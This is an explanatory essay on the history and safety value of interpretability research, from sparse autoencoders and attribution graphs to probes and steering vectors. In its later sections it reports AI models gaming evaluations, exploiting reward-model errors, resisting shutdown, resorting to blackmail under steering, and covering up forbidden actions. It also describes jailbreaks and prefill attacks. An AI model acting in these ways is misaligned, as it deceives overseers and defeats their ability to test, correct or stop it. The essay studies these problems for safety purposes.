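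### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Cammarata recounts that they scored the interpretability of its neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. This seemed to confirm that researchers needed to study something other than neurons.

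Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest dictionary had 34 million features. Going from a one-layer research model to a commercial one that quickly is good evidence that the method scales, at least for a company with a lot of computing power.

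But the dictionary covered only the middle layer of the model. It could show that a concept was active there, but explaining a behaviour would also require knowing which earlier features activated it and what it did to later ones. Even a perfect dictionary of one layer would therefore leave most of the model's computation unexplained. An autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and someone who reads only its features can't see what is missing.

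### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for connecting features across layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began by training a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. A transcoder receives MLP's *input* and tries to predict its *output*, so its features can stand in for the neurons. In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

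aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)
y′ˡ = Σₖ≤ˡ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer *l*, aˡ contains that layer's feature activations, and y′ˡ is the predicted MLP output. The JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. As before, the loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error. But this penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it more closely approximates the number of active features.

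Replacing the real outputs with the predicted ones gives a "replacement model". The best replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The researchers tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones. Even so, errors build up from layer to layer, and the replacement often behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

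Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections when they study a particular prompt. They add an "error node" at each point to supply whatever the transcoder missed, and they fix attention patterns at their values from the original model. The corrected version exactly matches the original's output on that prompt, but only because the researchers have filled the gaps with numbers nobody can interpret.

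With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows the features and error nodes active on the prompt, with these effects as the connections between them. Roughly a hundred features are active per token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. They then label the features and group them by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for all the explanations they wanted to give.

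### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. The graph suggested that it did some of both. The longer route has three steps:

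1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that raise the probability of "Austin".

The researchers tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

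The swap is the best evidence here because the graph didn't guarantee that Haiku would name the right city, whereas some effects of an intervention on other features follow automatically from how the researchers carry it out. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, so the circuit may be partly specific to states.

The method can also find things its users didn't expect, which was one of Olah's requirements in 2021. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise each line of a rhyming poem and choose the rhyme at the end. Instead, they found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", that were active before the model began the line. Suppressing these features changed how the line ended. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because the dictionary lacked features for the others or because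 Haiku doesn't always plan.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples are successes, so they can't show how well the method works on a typical prompt.

The indirect-object circuit and attribution graphs explain nearly opposite parts of the model. Wang and colleagues explained where attention heads attend but did not analyze the MLPs. Attribution graphs break the MLPs into features but take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. An attribution graph of Chinchilla would have left out much of what the correct letter heads do. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain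 attention patterns.

### Reading weights instead of prompts

Each graph covers a single prompt. The weights between features should help explain a model's behaviour on every prompt at once, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest weights made no sense, apparently because of interference between features. They got more sensible connections by favouring pairs of features that are often active together. But this method depends heavily on the text used to measure that activity, and it deals poorly with connections that suppress a feature.

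In August 2026, Anthropic researchers were still studying this problem in a one-layer transformer. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that they previously had no trained transformer in which they could point to particular misleading weights. Researchers can follow some of a commercial model's computation on one prompt, but to look for a description that holds on every prompt, Turner, Wu and Batson went back to one of the smallest models that can process language.

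Another approach is to train models that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each remaining component then has few connections, which leaves fewer places for unrelated computations to mix. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it for that task.

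A network with most of its weights at zero is less capable than a dense one of the same size, because it can store and compute less. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this difference, since it compares models with similar losses rather than the best models of each kind that someone could train on the same budget. A company that replaced its usual model with such a network would give up a lot of performance.

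*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also explores a way to interpret existing dense models. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert activations between it and a dense model, so that a computation could switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. If this worked for large models, people could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one, although they would still have to check that both use the same mechanism.

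*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of dense models. Its dense pretrained comparison was Pythia-70m, which is smaller than GPT-2 small. The result is fairly close to Olah's second test, a theory that explains every parameter, but only for networks that researchers designed to be interpretable.

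### The largest models by December 2026

Researchers have now looked inside some of the largest models, but their explanations become less complete as the models get bigger. Cammarata reports finding similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These findings are preliminary and cover what individual neurons do, not how the model combines them. They do suggest that researchers could sometimes study neurons directly instead of training a dictionary of features. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through MLP neurons, which avoids the large amount of compute needed to train a transcoder first. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, though, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant in June.

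A newer method uses written descriptions instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in the middle. The largest model they tried it on was Claude Opus 4.6, which they also helped to audit before its release.

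These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes. But training rewards the two copies only for reconstructing the activation and doesn't directly require the text to be true, so the researchers checked their main examples with other methods. Unlike a circuit, the text also describes only what information an activation contains, not how the model computed it.

AI systems now do some of this work. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write their descriptions of neurons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and these agents did better than those they were compared with. Grouping the features in an attribution graph, which Anthropic's team had done by hand, is also becoming easier to automate. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that tests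 each feature on slightly different prompts and groups the features that respond similarly. Its graphs averaged 0.83 on a measure of completeness and 0.53 on a stricter measure. The tests covered only two circuits, both about capitals and already well understood.

Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and would have to improve to handle the thousands of words that models write when they reason. The need for better methods has grown since then. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its outputs may reveal less about how it reached them.

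The two best-known teams in the field have also changed their goals. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda and Conmy, announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The people with the most experience of large models have decided to spend less time on full explanations, though this doesn't prove that such explanations are impossible.

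### What the later work inherited

Some of the methods for large models come directly from the early results. Lieberum and colleagues could measure the contributions of 5,200 components at once because the 2021 framework treated the residual stream as a sum. Their final test was a simplified form of causal scrubbing. Ameisen and colleagues credit the same framework with the idea of fixing attention patterns first and explaining them separately. The theory of superposition gave researchers a reason to build large dictionaries, although the 2026 findings about neurons have weakened it.

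Researchers also used the early circuits to test new tools. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combined sparse autoencoders with transcoders and tried them on induction and the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where researchers already knew roughly what circuits to expect.

Many of the same people did the later work. Nanda helped with the Chinchilla study, and Olah helped with Anthropic's dictionaries and graphs. Callum McDougall, who had studied copy suppression, helped with both *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Newcomers now have better tools than these researchers had when they started. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents tools that let anyone make attribution graphs for popular open models. Participants in a training programme led that work. Neuronpedia, a website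 that hosts such graphs, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

Other parts needed new ideas. None of the four early results included a way to replace a whole model's MLPs with millions of learned features, to account for the errors this causes, or to prune the resulting graph until a person could read it. Weight-sparse training and natural language autoencoders are newer still. Someone who funded interpretability in 2022 because the existing methods worked on small models would have been partly right, since those methods could find components in large models, but explaining the components required new methods that took several more years to develop.

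### Effort per explained behaviour

A direct comparison of effort is difficult because the explanations cover such different things:

| Study | Model size | What one explanation covers | Reported human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 117 million parameters | One behaviour, in 15 sentence templates | Five researchers and "considerable effort" |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 70 billion | The last steps of choosing a letter, on six topics | Seven authors, one of whom did most of the experiments |
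| Lindsey and colleagues | Not public | One prompt | A few hours, once the dictionary exists |

Human effort has not grown in proportion to model size. Chinchilla is 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, but studying it didn't take 600 times as many people. Anthropic's figure of a few hours per attribution graph would have seemed fast in 2022, but it leaves out the work of training the dictionary, which researchers can spread over many prompts, and the time spent on the roughly three in four prompts that yielded no satisfying insight. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each success takes about four times the reported hours.

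Explanations of larger models also cover fewer inputs. The account of modular addition applies to every input and the indirect-object circuit to a family of sentences, while an attribution graph applies to one prompt. Text length may now matter more than model size. Anthropic's figure of a few hours is for prompts of only tens of words. If the time grew only in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of reasoning would take a hundred times as long as a 30-word prompt, or several hundred hours.

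The best available figures on how the amount of material to interpret grows with model size come from inneratom-ai's comparison of open models. In the Gemma 3 models, the number of neurons needed per token grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.65. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3 million neurons per token. That growth rate would satisfy Olah's condition, but no team of people could read that many neurons, so whether the work stays practical depends mostly on how much of it AI agents can do reliably.

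## Whether the understanding beats simpler methods on safety tasks

Even if AI agents could reliably explain every neuron in a large model, there might be easier ways to find the model's faults. Testing whether the explanations are useful therefore requires a safety task, a score and a simpler method to compare against on the same task. Such tests were rare for years. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) noted that the promising results for sparse autoencoders each came from a detailed study of a single example, and that some of these studies compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods more rigorously than others.

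The usual rivals are linear probes and black-box questioning. To build a linear probe, researchers collect prompts with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and record the model's activation vector *x* for each prompt at one layer. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

score = w · x + b

is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probe reads the model's internals but doesn't explain how the model worked anything out. It is also extremely cheap. For Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, a probe on the residual stream has 3,585 numbers to fit, while a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features for the same layer has about 940 million. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes in 2016, five years before the first results on small transformers.

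Black-box questioning uses only the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Testers can vary the prompt or read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also try a prefill attack, in which they write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post in which Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, prefill attacks were the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge.

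### Detecting harmful prompts

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published results on whether autoencoders were useful outside research on autoencoders themselves.

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage there. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few autoencoder features might use only the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

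The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, using tricks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, none of which were in the training data.

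The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe using only the best autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

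The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar cases. Extra training on chat data still left a drop of 0.039 on new prompts.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the autoencoders did badly. Harmful intent may be too vague to break down into a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later found some support for the second explanation in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used artificial data with known features, much as the toy models of superposition did. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance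 in the data, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. This led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison. The autoencoder may therefore have contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Kantamneni and Engels could find such flaws more simply, by reading the passages that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

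Kantamneni and Engels compared autoencoders with simpler probes on many datasets and found that autoencoders rarely did better, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. However, Anthropic researchers found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology because they could combine a feature's activations across a whole prompt, though probes that use attention can do something similar. Another study found that autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, but not when all the text was in English.

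DeepMind's team lowered the priority of autoencoder research. It reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat simpler methods shouldn't be so hard, and it suspected that the field had over-invested in them. Still, the team didn't consider autoencoders useless, and said that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much.

The same experiment is encouraging for reading activations in general. Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that looking inside models might make it possible to block jailbreaks systematically. DeepMind's probe does something close to this with very little extra computation, although two new jailbreaks are a small sample of what determined attackers would try.

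But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has thought to look for. Olah's 2021 argument was about failures nobody had thought to test for, so in a fair test of it, the people searching must not know what the fault is.

### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

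The model had learned from its training documents about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these errors was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the errors, for example by adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

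All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover it. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, which the fourth team lacked, and the training data may have mattered more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the study but points out that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search". A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, so searching it is a realistic alternative to interpretability. DeepMind's team thought it highly unclear whether the approach would work on a real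 hidden goal, which need not come from documents that describe it.

The game is still some of the best evidence that autoencoders can help people discover things they weren't looking for. DeepMind's team also concluded that autoencoders are good for exploration but work poorly when researchers already know what they want to detect.

### Model internals in audits before release

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them, so the tests no longer showed how it would behave elsewhere.

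Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. To get one, they can run the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant concept and take the difference between the activations:

v = x(first prompt) − x(second prompt)

While the model takes a test, researchers replace each activation *x* with *x* − α*v*, where *v* is a vector for evaluation awareness and α sets the strength of the subtraction. With this vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases.

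Steering Sonnet is a strong example of using model internals to solve a problem that outside methods could not easily solve. The obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, is hard when the model can recognise text written by other language models. DeepMind's team couldn't think of any method it expected to outperform steering. Yet steering required little understanding of how Sonnet recognised tests. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Autoencoders did no better, though DeepMind's researchers would have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

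The 8% is also an imperfect measure of how Sonnet would behave if it thought a situation was real. The vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, so subtracting it could *cause* some of the misbehaviour. DeepMind's team doubted this but called it important to check. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several others stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, a form of misconduct the tests look for.

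In another case, DeepMind's researchers investigated a model's behaviour without needing its internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. After reading its chain of thought, the researchers guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so confusion may not explain every case.

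DeepMind also searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour, again by reading them rather than reverse-engineering the model. DeepMind's safety report on the model briefly discusses the results, which included some evaluation awareness and signs of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading."

In 2026, audits began to use newer tools, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to Claude Opus 4.6. The successes so far have relied on a mixture of methods:

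| Success | What did the work | Kind of method | Comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful prompts | Linear probe | Plain probe | Beat autoencoder features |
| Finding flaws in the examples for that probe | A feature for question marks | Later feature method | An ordinary probe can reveal similar flaws |
| Discovering a hidden objective | Autoencoders, provocation, data searches | Features and black-box methods | Searching the data may explain some of the success |
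| Exposing misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 | One steering vector | Plain direction | Autoencoders did no better |
| Explaining shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reading its reasoning, changing the prompt | Black-box | Internals were not needed |
| Auditing Opus 4.6 | Written descriptions of activations | Later method, related to features | Agents with the tool beat their rivals in a separate test on a misaligned model |

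None of these used the kind of circuit found in the early work. The nearest example is a 2024 study that Kantamneni and Engels mention, in which Marks and colleagues used circuits of autoencoder features to find and remove bias in a classifier.

The early circuit results from 2021 and 2022 have had some practical benefits outside safety. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, because designers could see that these models lacked an ability that transformers had. This use makes AI systems more capable rather than safer.

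### Nanda's change of direction

Neel Nanda worked on the 2021 framework and the study of induction heads, and led the analysis of modular addition. In his 2023 debate with Greenblatt and Shlegeris, he already doubted that anyone could explain nearly all of a language model.

By July 2025 Neel Nanda was no longer counting on full explanations. A forum post about his interview with Wiblin, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as saying that the idea of full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to give robust guarantees about it. Wiblin's summary of the interview suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they also use other techniques.

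In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this view policy for the team Nanda leads. The day after its publication, he opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

The change came partly because AI models had become more interesting to study. They now sometimes cheat on tasks, recognise when they are being tested or behave deceptively, so researchers can investigate these problems directly instead of hoping that lessons from simple behaviours will carry over. The models also write long chains of thought and use tools, and most existing interpretability methods work poorly in these settings.

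The team was also disappointed with progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. The errors that autoencoders leave showed no signs of going away. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other components compensated. This self-repair makes it hard to learn what a component does by removing it. Models designed to be interpretable showed no signs of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable ones.

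The team thinks that networks have some understandable structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded by studying the structure and has made little progress on the heuristics. If so, the early circuits were real discoveries but a poor guide to how much of a model people would be able to explain.

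The team's new approach is to judge research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. For example, to prepare for finding hidden goals in powerful systems, researchers could give a current model a known goal and see whether other researchers can extract it. Under this approach, researchers should try prompting, probes and steering first, and develop more complicated methods only if these fail. The team regrets spending much of 2024 on making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody could say how accurate they had to be to be useful.

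In the post, the team also discourages most work of the kind that produced the early results. It leaves toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small off its list of promising settings, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It doesn't rule such projects out, but asks for a more convincing explanation of how they would help. The team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't say it could never work, but argues that most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere.

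### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers but was not speaking for the company, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared the simpler methods to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often that the programmer had several things wrong. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of AI is about to break it.

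To show progress, Gao compared the indirect-object circuit with the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The sparse models' circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and one person can often fully understand one in a day. They also pass a slightly harder test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over general text, not just over sentences from the task.

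This is a large improvement, but Gao's team trained new networks to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models. Gao also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter thought that answering a single question with certainty would be nearly as hard, because it would mean ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. The commenter had once hoped for arguments that were convincing without being proofs, but found that even these are difficult because of self-repair and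 heads that work against the model's answer, both of which appear in the indirect-object circuit.

Another commenter gave what may be a better reason to continue. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects bad intentions, the model may keep those intentions in a form the probe can't detect. Someone who understood where the intentions came from might be able to correct the cause. A simpler method could therefore do better in today's comparisons and still fail when people start to depend on it. It is unclear whether deeper explanations would hold up better under the same pressure, because nobody has such an explanation of a frontier model to test.

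Critics also objected to this standard for judging interpretability. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that scientists can rarely foresee what their most important discoveries will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of theirs. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research requires substantial resources that black-box methods don't, and that if both have to compete on the same tasks, the research that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example. No one can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be made up.

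DeepMind's team had partly conceded this. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs, but agreed that it needs some. The team expected researchers to do too much of it anyway, because it is enjoyable. Gao and Nanda both want measurable progress. They disagree mainly about whether a more faithful explanation counts as progress before anyone has used it.

### What the large teams work on now

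Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's during 2026, for more urgent reasons. In the December update on the team's priorities, Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way. The team has put a lot of work into these investigations, and is also developing ways to catch misbehaviour as it happens in training and deployment.

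Lindsey also expects black-box methods to get worse. The update cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, and a report from OpenAI that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading a model's activations will become more valuable even if interpretability methods don't improve, because the easiest alternative, reading its chain of thought, will be less reliable. But linear probes would become more valuable too, so the trend is a better argument for looking inside models than for reverse-engineering them.

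The team still does some basic research on how models think and how training generalises. In June 2026, Anthropic still called autoencoders a valuable tool. One of its newer methods, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. In October, Anthropic described an improved version that discards the noisiest positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens applies a single matrix at each layer, so in form it is closer to a linear probe than to a circuit.

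## Arguments over what success on small models implies

People deciding whether to work on interpretability in 2022 or early 2023 had a handful of explanations of small models and had to guess what these implied about large ones. Comparisons with probes and prompting came later. Some thought the results made success on large models much more likely, while others thought researchers would have produced results like these even if the methods could never scale.

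### How far the successes should move a forecast

Bayes' rule separates what someone believed beforehand from what new evidence adds. Let H be the hypothesis that people can reverse-engineer networks at scale, and let E be the successes on small models. Then

P(H | E) ÷ P(not H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the successes are if H is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the successes shouldn't change anyone's confidence in H, however impressive they are.

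Take someone who starts by giving H a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Suppose researchers pick one behaviour of a small model at random, and that they would manage to explain it 60% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Other ways of choosing the behaviour make the same success worth much less:

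| How researchers choose | Chance of success if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour at random | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| One that looks easy | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Ten at random, publishing one that works | 99.99% | 89% | 1.12 | 22% |

The last row assumes that the ten attempts are independent and that nobody hears about the failures. Researchers can correct much of this distortion by publishing how often they fail. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts.

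Three independent successes on randomly chosen behaviours would raise the same person's confidence from 20% to 87%, but three successes on easy behaviours would raise it only to 30%. The real results weren't fully independent either, since Nanda, for example, worked on both induction heads and modular addition.

Selection does much less to weaken the claim that networks contain some structure people can understand. If they contained none, researchers could have tried a thousand behaviours without explaining any of them. The main worry is then that an explanation might look convincing even when the network lacks the structure it describes.

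Lucius Bushnaq raised a similar worry about sparse autoencoders in the comments on the 2023 debate between Greenblatt and colleagues. A model that draws animals might have early layers that turn "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and later layers that draw from those numbers alone. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find a "giraffe" feature, but that feature would come from the data, since nothing in those layers uses the idea of a giraffe.

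Sam Marks replied with an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often this happens. He and two collaborators trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, both with its learned weights and with its weights randomised. Most features from the randomised model followed no obvious pattern, and the clearest ones only picked out single tokens such as "man". When the researchers randomised everything except the word embeddings, they also found features for groups like "make", "makes" and "making". So the data and the embeddings supply a little of the readable structure, but most of it seems to come from what the rest of the model has learned.

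There was much less evidence on scale. When Daniel Filan asked Nanda on the podcast AXRP (2023) how far insights from small models would carry over to larger ones, Nanda called it an empirical question without much data. His main example of an insight that did carry over was induction heads, which recur in models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

### Why Christiano thought scale could wait

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, made the best-known argument for not worrying about whether these methods would scale in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, his response to the request for proposals that contained Olah's prompt. He wrote it in November 2021, just before the first of the four results. Christiano thought the bottleneck was that people almost never understood any part of a network well, and that having good methods that scaled badly would be a better problem to have.

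He expected that, in the long run, people could probably automate the same steps a researcher takes to understand a network, efficiently enough to apply them to the largest models. People would also learn about networks in general from each worked example, and might learn how to write an algorithm that scales. If computation turned out to be the only obstacle, he expected very rapid progress, because interpretability would then be one of the easiest parts of machine learning to work on.

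Christiano also said he would change his mind and suggest focusing on scalability if people had many examples of understanding small circuits, but the work wasn't getting easier or teaching them anything general. Five years later there are many examples, but it's hard to say whether the rest of the condition holds. Researchers have learned some general things, such as how heads in different layers combine. Circuits in weight-sparse models take less work to understand, but OpenAI trained those models to be readable. Attribution graphs are quick partly because each one covers only one prompt.

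His prediction about automation looks right so far, since AI agents now write descriptions of neurons and investigate misaligned models. But automating a human method only produces more explanations of the same quality. If a person who follows all the steps gets an explanation that recovers 35% of the loss, agents that follow the same steps will get explanations that recover about as much.

Christiano's favourite example came from *Curve Circuits*, where setting the curve detectors in InceptionV1 to zero reduced its accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting hand-written ones recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought this was "the right game to be playing", but he wanted replacements that worked at least as well as the originals. He also warned that the sample was small, that curve detectors might be one of the easiest circuits, and that replacing even one random neuron could be much harder.

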